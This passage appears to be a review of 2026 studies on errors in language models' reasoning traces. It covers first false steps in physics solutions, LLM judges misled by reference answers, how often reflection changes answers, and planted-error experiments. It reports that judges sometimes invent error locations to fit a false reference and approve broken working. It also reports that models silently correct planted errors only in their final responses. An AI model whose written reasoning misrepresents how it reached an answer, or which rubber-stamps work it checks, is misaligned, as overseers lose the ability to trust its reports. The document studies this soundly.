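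A shortcut may contain no false steps. In Ren and colleagues' main example, the question asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give a particular 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, tests nearby odd numbers, and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. Their objection is a fair criticism of what the question tests, but it doesn't show a flaw in the model's argument.

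### The physics solutions

In a narrower study, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked only for false statements. They gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had an exact answer. The answer key was wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, so they used corrected answers where needed.

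Each model wrote one solution per question, in numbered steps meant for a reader, for a total of 237 solutions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) points out that the developers do not publish their models' raw reasoning. The raw text probably contains more abandoned attempts and repaired errors than the solutions do.

Yeadon and colleagues defined the first false step as the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They applied the definition strictly:

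- A false claim counts even if the model later repairs it or never uses it.
- Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made while trying it is.
- Leaving out a proof is not an error.

The researchers gave annotators an example in which step 2 has a body falling from a height of 2R, although the height in the problem is R, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. The researchers preferred this target because identifying the step most responsible for the answer would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

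Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 challenged those labels and produced its own, and Claude made the final decision. The lead author then combined the physicists' labels with the models' and settled disagreements without seeing which source each label came from.

There were 83 solutions with a wrong answer and 154 with a correct one. Of the 154, 130 had no false step in the working and 24, or about 16%, had one. That share is well below the 51.8% in ProcessBench, even though the questions are harder. The newer models and the definition of an error, which leaves out gaps, could both have lowered it, but the data cannot separate the two effects. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that the annotators knew the correct answers and so may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached them.

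### How well annotators agreed

In a pilot study, six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions. They agreed much more on whether a solution contained an error than on where the error was.

| Comparison | Answer correct? | Any false step? | Same first false step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pilot annotators | 93.0% | 85.9% | 43.4% | 64.3% |
| Physicists and models, main study | 95.6% | 79.3% | 51.4% | Not reported |

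In the main study, where both sources named a step, they named the same one in only 51.4% of solutions. That is still far better than the 15.1% expected from picking steps at random. The lead author had to settle the location in 16 of the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a false step.

Readers in the pilot disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. When a model tries an idea that doesn't work, readers can differ on whether it is a false claim or a reasonable experiment. Long reasoning traces are full of such passages, so readers could well agree less on those traces than on these short solutions.

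### What the 24 errors were

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 solutions by how the error related to the answer.

| Relation to the answer | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned exploration | 8 | The model claims that the rank of a matrix is 1, later calculates that it is d, and continues with d |
| Side claim | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude |
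| Slip that the answer is insensitive to | 7 | The same wrong factor appears twice and cancels |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | The model counts correctly for the wrong reasons |

The last example comes from a question about a theory with extra dimensions. The theory's equations allow only certain values of a quantity, and the task was to count those below 14. The model argued that, apart from zero, the values come in exactly equal pairs. It then used a wrong formula to estimate the first pair, put it below 14, and answered three. The two values in that pair actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three is correct. Zero plus any number of pairs is odd, so the model's argument would have failed with a limit of 11.82, where the right answer is two.

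In the other lucky case, the question is whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" and gave the decrease in amplitude as its reason. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

Two lucky answers out of 154 is reassuringly few, but omitted derivations don't count as errors here. A model that recalled an answer and wrote a thin but true justification would count as error-free. The figure therefore doesn't contradict the much higher shortcut rates that Ren and colleagues found on similar questions.

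Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) still reached the correct answer. The share was higher in *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), which studied a different kind of task. Ten models answered questions from supplied texts, some requiring facts from several passages and others taken from logic exams. People labelled each step of 437 traces as faithful or unfaithful to the text. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% ended in the correct answer (47.3% for the logic questions and 51.6% for the fact-finding ones).

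An unfaithful step is not necessarily false. If a model adds a true fact from memory that the passages don't contain, the step counts as unfaithful, but the answer may well be right. Pham and colleagues also made the test set difficult by filling it with traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed. The 49.5% is good evidence that correct answers can follow unsupported steps, but it is not an estimate of how often they do in ordinary use. In ReasoningFlow's traces, the answer did not depend on most of the errors, which also helps explain why many flawed traces reach correct answers.

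### What judges do with the answer

A person or model checking a solution often has the correct answer. To find out whether this helps, Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to judge whether each solution contained a false step and, if so, to identify the first one. The models did this once without the reference answer and once with it. When they provided the reference, the researchers told the models that it was known to be correct and warned them that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

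| Average over eight judges | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Names the first false step exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Names an earlier step | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Names a later step | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Names no step | 0.383 | 0.165 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. The other rows cover only the 107 solutions with a false step.

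The improvement in detection came entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that judges flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 correct-but-flawed solutions, the share flagged changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to 0.030), so there is no sign that the answer helped with these, and it may have hurt. Flagging a solution only if its answer differs from the key, without reading the working, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which is better than the judges' average. However, this method would miss all 24 correct-but-flawed solutions and can't locate errors.

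These averages include some weak and old models. Claude Fable 5, the best judge when not given the answer, flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and accepted 96% of the sound ones. When given the answer, the much weaker Qwen3-32B was nearly as good as Claude Fable 5 at flagging solutions with wrong answers (0.962 against 0.988), as one would expect if both were mainly comparing answers.

When judges were given the answer, they also named later steps. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the judges may be working backwards from the conclusion, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Some of these late choices might be good ones if the goal is to find the step that determines the answer. In the example with 2R, a judge that names step 7 has found that step, but the scoring counts it as a miss. Because the study labelled only the first false step, it can't show how many late choices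 were decisive steps.

A further experiment kept the working the same and changed only the reference answer. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, seven of the judges received the solution's own wrong answer as the "known correct" one. Their flag rate was 0.659 lower than with the true reference and 0.389 lower than with no reference. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had named exactly the right step as the error. The judge accepted the solution in 98 of these cases when given the false reference, compared with 2 when given the true one. Strong judges were also affected, and Fable 5's flag rate fell from 0.833 without a reference to 0.192 with the false one.

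Giving judges a wrong reference answer for a sound solution had the opposite effect, raising the share they flagged by 0.580. In 83% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the working, where the labels show no error. It is reasonable for judges to trust a reference they've been told is correct, but their account of where a solution went wrong can then be made up to fit the verdict.

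Yeadon and colleagues also showed judges one step at a time, with the later steps and the reference answer hidden. This is closer to how a search over prefixes would use judges. The judges identified the exact first false step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.1% when they could see the whole solution.

When solutions have only about ten steps, a near miss is weak evidence that a judge has found roughly the right region. In *C2-Faith*, a study of errors inserted into solutions, Mittal and Arike (2026) take the rise in accuracy at wider tolerances as a sign that judges do find it. But in the physics solutions, allowing a miss of one step raised the judges' average by 0.111, and it would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by 0.136.

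### Other tests of the same weakness

In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) also gave models the correct answer when asking them to check steps for errors. They tested four models on three types of error. Having the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations, and its effect in the other was negligible.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, created mathematics solutions with correct answers but broken reasoning by shuffling the steps, removing a step, removing a premise from the question, or substituting a circular argument. Claude Fable 5 did best, marking down 83.4% of these solutions, while GPT-5 marked down 51.6%. All the models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. In a separate test on grade-school problems, 195 people marked down 74.5% of the broken solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems,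 a much smaller gap than the models showed.

The judges' written reasoning suggests why they fail. One broken solution justifies its correct answer, 20 trucks out of 60 vehicles, with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra supplied the missing argument itself, crediting the student with an equation, t + 2t = 60, that does not appear in the solution, and gave full marks.

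This weakness affects published scores. A common measure, Pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem gives the correct answer. A variant called CoT-Pass@k counts an attempt as a success only if a language-model judge also approves the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested such judges on 720 correct solutions, each in its original form and with four kinds of edit. Each judge gave three verdicts on a solution, which passed if approvals outnumbered rejections.

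| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the working deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the working had no measurable effect on any judge's assessment. A wrong final answer strongly affected the assessments by DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but less so when the same wrong value also appeared throughout the working. R1-distill, the judge used when CoT-Pass@k was introduced, accepted most of the wrong final answers.

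The number edit is a mild test because it changes one figure and leaves the following steps as they were, and those steps often still use the original value. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand how much each edit mattered. A judge assessing only whether the conclusion holds could reasonably accept many of these solutions. But the judges' instructions were to look for calculation errors even if the final answer was correct, so accepting these solutions was a mistake.

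Qwen3.6, used as the judge for two generations of small models, passed 61.6% of the older models' correct-answer solutions and 94.8% of the newer models'. At 64 attempts, the gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k shrank from 19.7 percentage points to 4.1. The newer models may well reason better, but these results are weak evidence of it because the judge misses inserted errors.

### Whether a harmless false step matters

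One view is that a false step doesn't matter when the answer is right and doesn't depend on it, since the task was to give an answer. The other view is that it does matter, because the working is evidence of the model's method. A model that uses a wrong formula once may use it again on a problem where nothing cancels out the error.

Researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine were similarly divided about reasoning models in general. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said it was more productive to talk about what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wanted "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the models even where results are hard to check.

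Different examples from the 24 physics solutions support each view. The view that the conclusion stands is strongest where the model repaired its error. In the matrix example, the model claims a rank of 1, then calculates the correct rank and uses that instead, so the argument is complete without the false claim. The working is still evidence of the model's method, but that method includes checking. The model might miss the same mistake next time, but a solution in which it caught and repaired the mistake is weak evidence that it would.

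The side claims are harmless only for the question asked. The solution gives the correct amplitude for the wave, but a reader who also takes the phase from it will get the phase wrong. This matters if people learn physics from the solutions or if a model's later work builds on them.

The view that a model's working shows its method is most convincing when errors happen to cancel. In one solution, the model calculates a quantity as the product of two parts, and its formula for each part contains an extra factor that is always 1 or −1. Multiplying the parts squares the factor, which makes it 1. But the factor is −1 when n, a number in the formula, is 3, so the same method would have given the wrong sign if the question had asked for only one part. The two lucky answers are similar, as a limit of 11.82 instead of 14 shows.

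An answer key also makes it easier to say that the conclusion stands. Without one, a reader who finds the wrong factor has to redo the calculation to learn that it cancels, because the solution reached the right answer without showing that it was right.

A false step is also less useful for predicting the next attempt if the model doesn't rely on what it writes. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that traces may work more like mumbling to jog one's memory, with little need for the words to be true. In 2025, his group replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. If this result holds widely, a false step and a page of true ones are both weak evidence about the model's method, and readers have to check the answer some other way before trusting it.

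Mang and colleagues found signs that some answers come from outside the written argument. They made their small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems where it had used a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. Allowing 64 guesses is generous, but the difference fits their explanation that the model sometimes recalls an answer and attaches it to a failed derivation. Such a model could do badly on a new problem with no answer to recall.

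The case against ignoring flawed working is stronger in training, because rewarding a correct answer reinforces everything before it. Ye and colleagues give an example in which four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the fewest weighings that identify it. The model starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, then narrows down the suspects according to which side is heavier or whether they balance. But genuine coins would put 3 grams against 8, so the two sides should not balance anyway. The model's answer of two weighings is still correct, so it gets full reward for a useless procedure.

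Mang and colleagues instead trained a model with rewards for sound working, using a marking scheme for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, and on four sets of mathematics problems the model also did better than one rewarded only for correct answers. This suggests that at least some flaws in correct solutions reduce accuracy later, though miracle steps are a more serious fault than a corrected slip.

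Each model answered each physics question only once, so the data don't show whether the harmless slips would recur. Sampling the same question many times would help separate a one-off slip from an error the model makes repeatedly. Until someone does that, a sensible rule for training is to reject solutions whose answer depends on a false step, even if the errors cancel, and to keep those where the model corrected the step. A reward that penalized every first false step would also penalize the model for showing its corrections.

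## Tracking answers through a trace: how often reflection changes the result

Judging every step of a long trace is slow. It is much easier to look only at the answers the model writes along the way. The method is to find every candidate answer, mark each one right or wrong against the answer key, and count how often the mark changes from one candidate to the next.

In the counting example, where the right answer is 33, the model writes 37 in step 5 and again in step 7. This counts as a wrong answer followed by the same wrong answer. The mistake in step 1 and its correction in step 2 are not recorded, because neither step answers the question.

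### Counting the changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, applied this method to eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems:

- the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American high-school contest (30 problems each, 32 traces per problem)
- the AMC, an easier contest (83 problems, 4 traces each)
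- OlympiadBench (675 problems, 1 trace each)
- MATH-500, the easiest set (500 problems, 1 trace each).

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and listed the lines that stated an answer or were one trivial step from it. For example, if the question asks for a number's last three digits, a line that gives the whole number counts. A rule-based program then marked the answers.

Four people checked 426 of the extracted candidates, from 100 traces, and accepted about 94%. They saw only the lines the extractor had picked out, so the check provides little evidence about candidates the extractor missed. More reassuringly, two models with two different prompts located the first candidate in similar places.

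Kang and colleagues use "reflection" to mean the text between one candidate answer and the next, a narrower sense than in most papers. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

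### How many wrong answers get repaired

The 2% figure is easy to misread because most reflections start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five candidate answers each, giving 400 consecutive pairs. In 80 traces, every candidate is right. The other 20 start with a wrong answer, and the model corrects 5 of them. It has then corrected a quarter of its wrong first answers, though just 1.25% of the pairs go from wrong to right.

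Kang and colleagues also report the accuracy of first and final answers, which gives a better estimate. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives the net share repaired, after subtracting any right answers the model changed to wrong ones.

| Model | Problems | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
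| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OlympiadBench | 78.4% | 82.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

So "wrong stays wrong" is close to true on the AIME but plainly false on MATH-500. Some of the MATH-500 repairs may be extraction mistakes, since the extractor got about 6% of candidates wrong and only 5% to 8% of first answers there were marked wrong. Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, using a smaller model to detect it. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 3.0 points, less than the 5.2 points expected from the table. Reflection does repair some wrong answers on MATH-500, but probably fewer than the table shows.

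*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It compares the first complete solution in a trace with later ones, using two Qwen3 models and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Its figures imply that 92% to 99% of wrong first solutions stayed wrong on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions.

Jiang and colleagues also found that answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, for every model on both sets. This is harder to accept, because Kang and colleagues usually found a small net gain. Also, when Jiang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop early without changing anything else, its AIME 2025 accuracy rose only from 61.1% to 61.3%. If later solutions lowered accuracy as much as their table suggests, stopping early should have raised it by several points.

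No published study appears to have repeated Kang and colleagues' count on the leading models of 2026, and outsiders can't do so for closed models without the raw traces. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence from newer models working on spatial puzzles. It reports that open-weight models rarely correct a wrong belief formed early in their reasoning and tend to invent evidence for it instead. These puzzles depend on reading screenshots, so the result may not apply to mathematics.

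### Training on traces with more reflection

If reflection rarely changes the answer, it is odd that models trained on long reflective traces do so much better. Kang and colleagues tested this by cutting the same kind of trace at different points:

1. They collected traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times.
2. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the original model write the final response from there.
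3. This gave six training sets. They trimmed each to 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces had 6,754 problems and the one with the longest had 3,405.
4. They trained two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

Training on the longest traces written by Qwen3-8B gave an accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and corrections for 1.15. Reflective text in the training data therefore seems to help models get the first answer right. Kang and colleagues suggest that it shows them several ways to solve the same problem.

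These traces mostly show a model confirming a right answer, so they were unlikely to teach correction. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training traces that change a wrong answer to a right one, from none to all. After training, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one was between 3.6% and 5.9% for every training set, with no upward trend as the share rose.

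Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Models can apparently become more accurate without getting much better at correcting wrong answers.

### Why steps change more often than answers

These results are compatible with the frequent repair of single steps in annotated traces. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) separates reflection that follows an answer from reflection during the working, and counting candidate answers covers only reflection that follows an answer. Using one of its intermediate definitions of backtracking, *The Shape of Overthinking* found it in at least 93% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones on AIME problems.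 On the 2024 problems, backtracking typically began after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones.

Researchers can also track how the answer changes before the model states one. They cut the trace after a given step, close the reasoning, and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence. On tasks such as choosing a tool, the forced answer hardly ever changed, as the title suggests. But on mathematics problems with numeric answers, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at least once in about 80% of traces, and an average of seven times per trace. Many of these changes were brief, and the average fell to 1.6 when a new answer had to last for several steps to count.

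A wrong forced answer doesn't mean that the prefix contains an error, because the model may not have finished the calculation. This makes forced answers a poor test to use when searching for mistakes, though they show that "wrong stays wrong" fails badly before the first stated answer.

The mistakes that remain when the model states an answer are also a selected group. The model has often had several chances to detect them, and its usual checks have failed, as the check in step 6 of the counting example did.

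Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its work. The model corrected the error 67.1% of the time when it was still on its first solution, but only about 5% of the time once it had moved on to later solutions. In 64.2% of these later cases it changed the wording but went on reasoning from the mistake, and in the rest it kept the error.

Stating a wrong answer in a trace may not by itself keep a model from reaching the right one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 prefixes from which a small reasoning model could already give the right answer, and inserted a sentence claiming a different answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right 32.2% of the time. When allowed to continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the sentence. A model that reaches a wrong answer on its own is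 in a different position, because its own reasoning supports that answer.

### Narrowing the search

With an answer key, candidate answers give a cheap way to shorten the search of a failed trace:

1. Mark every candidate answer right or wrong.
2. If all of them are wrong, search from the start of the trace to the first candidate.
3. If some are right, search from the last right candidate to the wrong one after it.

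Step 2 relies on the finding that models mostly confirm the answer they already have. If the first answer had been right, the model would probably have kept it, so the error behind the first wrong answer is a good candidate for the decisive error. This inference is weaker when a later answer is wrong in a different way, because the final answer may then come from a separate attempt with its own mistake.

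The method saves least on hard problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,705 after it. Dropping everything after the candidate removes 23% of the text, less than the half that a single binary search test would remove. On MATH-500 it removes 48%.

The model also makes most of its corrections in the remaining text, so a binary search for an uncorrected error can still end at one the model has already fixed. The assumption that "wrong stays wrong" is most reliable in the part of the trace with the fewest errors left to find.

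### Right answers that the model gives up

Step 3 is for traces in which the model had the right answer and lost it. To find out how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to answer every 512 tokens in its traces on MATH-500. They found 379 traces with a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens, and sampled four rollouts from the point in each trace where the answer was first right. On average, 3.6% of these rollouts ended with a wrong answer. In 348 of the 379 traces, all four rollouts ended with the right answer.

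The losses were concentrated in a few problems. When the original trace ended in a wrong answer, 47.9% of new rollouts kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. A newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, changed an early right answer to a wrong final one in 1.9% of its traces.

These rates are low partly because most traces succeed, and the pattern is more common among the traces that fail. On OlympiadBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost an early right answer in 3.8% of all traces. Only 48.8% of its final answers were right, so these cases made up about 7% of its failed traces. The true share could be higher because the checks were so far apart.

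*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates in models that reason about images. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, five models lost a right answer in 6.6% to 14.2% of cases. The test forced an answer before the first line and after every line, so a lucky early guess that the model later dropped counts as a loss. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the rate was higher for free-form questions (24%) than for multiple-choice ones (11%), although guessing is easier with multiple choice. This is a reasonable argument that luck doesn't explain all the losses, but the two kinds of question may differ in other ways too.

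When a model gives up a right answer, it often does so explicitly. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 cases of this in a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME traces. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model openly reconsidered the right answer and abandoned it. In one, it correctly counts 220 arrangements, questions whether it counted some of them twice, and changes the answer to 198. The decisive error is in the reflection, and marking the candidate answers in the trace shows where it is.

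### Longer traces and harder problems

Accuracy often falls as traces get longer, mostly because harder problems tend to produce longer traces. Figures like these therefore don't show that long reflection makes answers worse.

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of changes in the answers from the effect of changes in which traces remained unfinished. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the small model's accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Forced answers from traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points over this range, but the change in which traces remained lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. The same kind of change caused every drop in accuracy among unfinished traces in their other tests.

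Difficulty also distorts comparisons between traces with and without a change of approach. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for such changes in more than a million traces, mostly from small models, and found them in about 6%. On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 14.4% of traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. Comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8. The change may not cause even this remaining gap, since a model is more likely to switch approach when an attempt is already going badly.

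Kang and colleagues' counts have a related bias. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025, so each easy problem adds more confirmations to the total.

### Evidence that revision helps

Models do better when asked to reconsider. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each mathematics problem a second time with an added instruction to think again, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, about 23% of each group. Accuracy therefore rose because there were more wrong answers to begin with, and the instruction did not make the model good at telling which answers needed changing.

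*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found similarly mixed effects from inserting "Wait" after an answer and letting the model continue. On some problems, the success rate rose from 0 in 20 samples to nearly 100% within a few rounds. On others, it fell or stayed the same.

Changes of answer look more useful in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026). A latent reasoning model does its intermediate work in its internal activations instead of in text. The study's model has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same layers 30 times. Cui and Ye read off its preferred answer after each pass. On 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer for at least three passes and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest.

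Only 52% of the switches ended on the right answer, though. With four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer would be right a third of the time. The comparison also doesn't show that switching caused the higher accuracy. A preference partway through the passes is more like a forced answer than a stated one, so frequent changes are to be expected given the mathematics results.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested revision on a task with many possible answers. Eight models had to write trick questions that had a tempting wrong answer and were not copied from published tests. The models then reflected on the questions that had failed and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

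This score could not go down, because the models kept every question that had already passed. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of guided reflection. Failed second attempts had the same type of fault as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected from how common each fault was. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having another try. The models had been told which questions were faulty, which is more help than a model gets when it checks its own work mid-trace.

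## Planted errors: when models recover and when they do not

Hard problems lead to more false steps and more wrong answers, so the two are correlated in ordinary traces even when the false steps don't cause the wrong answers. To measure the effect of a false step, researchers plant one in a prefix, let the model continue, and compare the results with continuations from the same prefix without it. Any difference in accuracy beyond chance then comes from the added text.

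In the counting example, suppose the model has correctly counted 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and a researcher inserts the claim that 4 numbers are in both lists. The model might then:

- write "wait, 12 is in both lists, so there are 8" (an acknowledged correction)
- write 25 + 16 − 8 = 33 without mentioning the 4 (a silent correction)
- subtract 4 and answer 37.

The planted-error design goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used it to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The paper took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was ignoring the text. But a reasoning model may also keep its answer because it found the mistake, so later studies look at which of the two happened.

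A model may respond differently to a planted error than to one of its own. The errors left in its own trace are the ones its usual checks missed, while a planted error may be one it would never make. The inserted text can also stand out. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote "Wait" and checked an inserted step that was correct but written by a different model. A model that stops to check unfamiliar-looking text will probably catch more planted errors than errors of its own.

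Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders usually can't write into a closed model's reasoning. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tried presenting the planted text to closed models as an earlier reply in the conversation, but GPT-5.1 often treated it as someone else's work and criticised it.

Researchers can keep the errors natural by using the model's own failures. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cuts wrong answers at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and samples 32 rollouts from each. The drawback is that nobody knows exactly where the error is.

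### When the opening is wrong

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies errors at the start of a trace. Its "first step" is everything up to the first "Alternatively", which amounts to a whole opening attempt and is often more than a thousand tokens long. Two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote 64 traces for 60 AIME questions. The researchers counted an opening as wrong if the model gave a wrong answer when forced to answer at that point.

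For the first model, final accuracy was 40% lower after a wrong opening than after a right one. The drop was 43% on the hardest questions and 33% on the easiest. The correlation between a right opening and a right final answer was 0.60. These figures are hard to interpret because some forced answers may have been wrong only because the model had not finished working.

In the same paper, Liao and colleagues also tested planted errors. They took the summary a model had written after solving a problem, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and began a new trace with the rest, followed by "Alternatively". In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The first model's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the correct opening to 28.5% with the altered one, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

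That is a very large effect for one changed number. Zhou and colleagues found that a bare sentence claiming a different answer did almost no harm if the model could continue. The wrong answer that Liao and colleagues planted came at the end of an otherwise sound derivation, which probably made it more convincing. The first model wrote only about 1,120 more tokens on average, too few for much rechecking of a competition problem.

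They also built a benchmark of flawed openings, called LaBoR:

1. They collected 100 recent competition questions.
2. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote up to eight openings for each, and they kept the 495 that led to a wrong forced answer.
3. They removed any opening from which that model or its 14-billion-parameter sibling went on to reach the right answer, which left 301.
4. They picked one opening per question, for a final set of 53.

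These are errors that one model made naturally, planted in the reasoning of others. Liao and colleagues report how far accuracy fell but not how often models recovered. Most of the eight models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points compared with answering from scratch, or about two to six of the 53 questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% and lost no accuracy.

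The drops are surprisingly small for openings chosen because two models had failed to recover from them. This may be partly because step 3 also keeps questions those two models couldn't have solved from any opening. The drops are also much smaller than the ones the altered summaries caused in the two smaller models.

### Corrections that appear only in the answer

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted simpler errors. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500, GPT-5 wrote the start of a solution and stopped right after a mistake in the first plausible calculation. The researchers put this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue.

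In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output continues with 6 and ends its reasoning at $20. Then, in its response after the trace, it calculates 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake.

This was the usual outcome on GSM8K for all three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B in the table). Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error in the trace.

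| Model | GSM8K: corrected in the trace | GSM8K: corrected only in the response | MATH-500: corrected only in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | Under 6% | 55.1% | 41.0% |
| R1-14B | Under 6% | 77.4% | 58.2% |
| R1-32B | Under 6% | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% | 20.1% | 5.8% or 10.8% (the paper gives both) |

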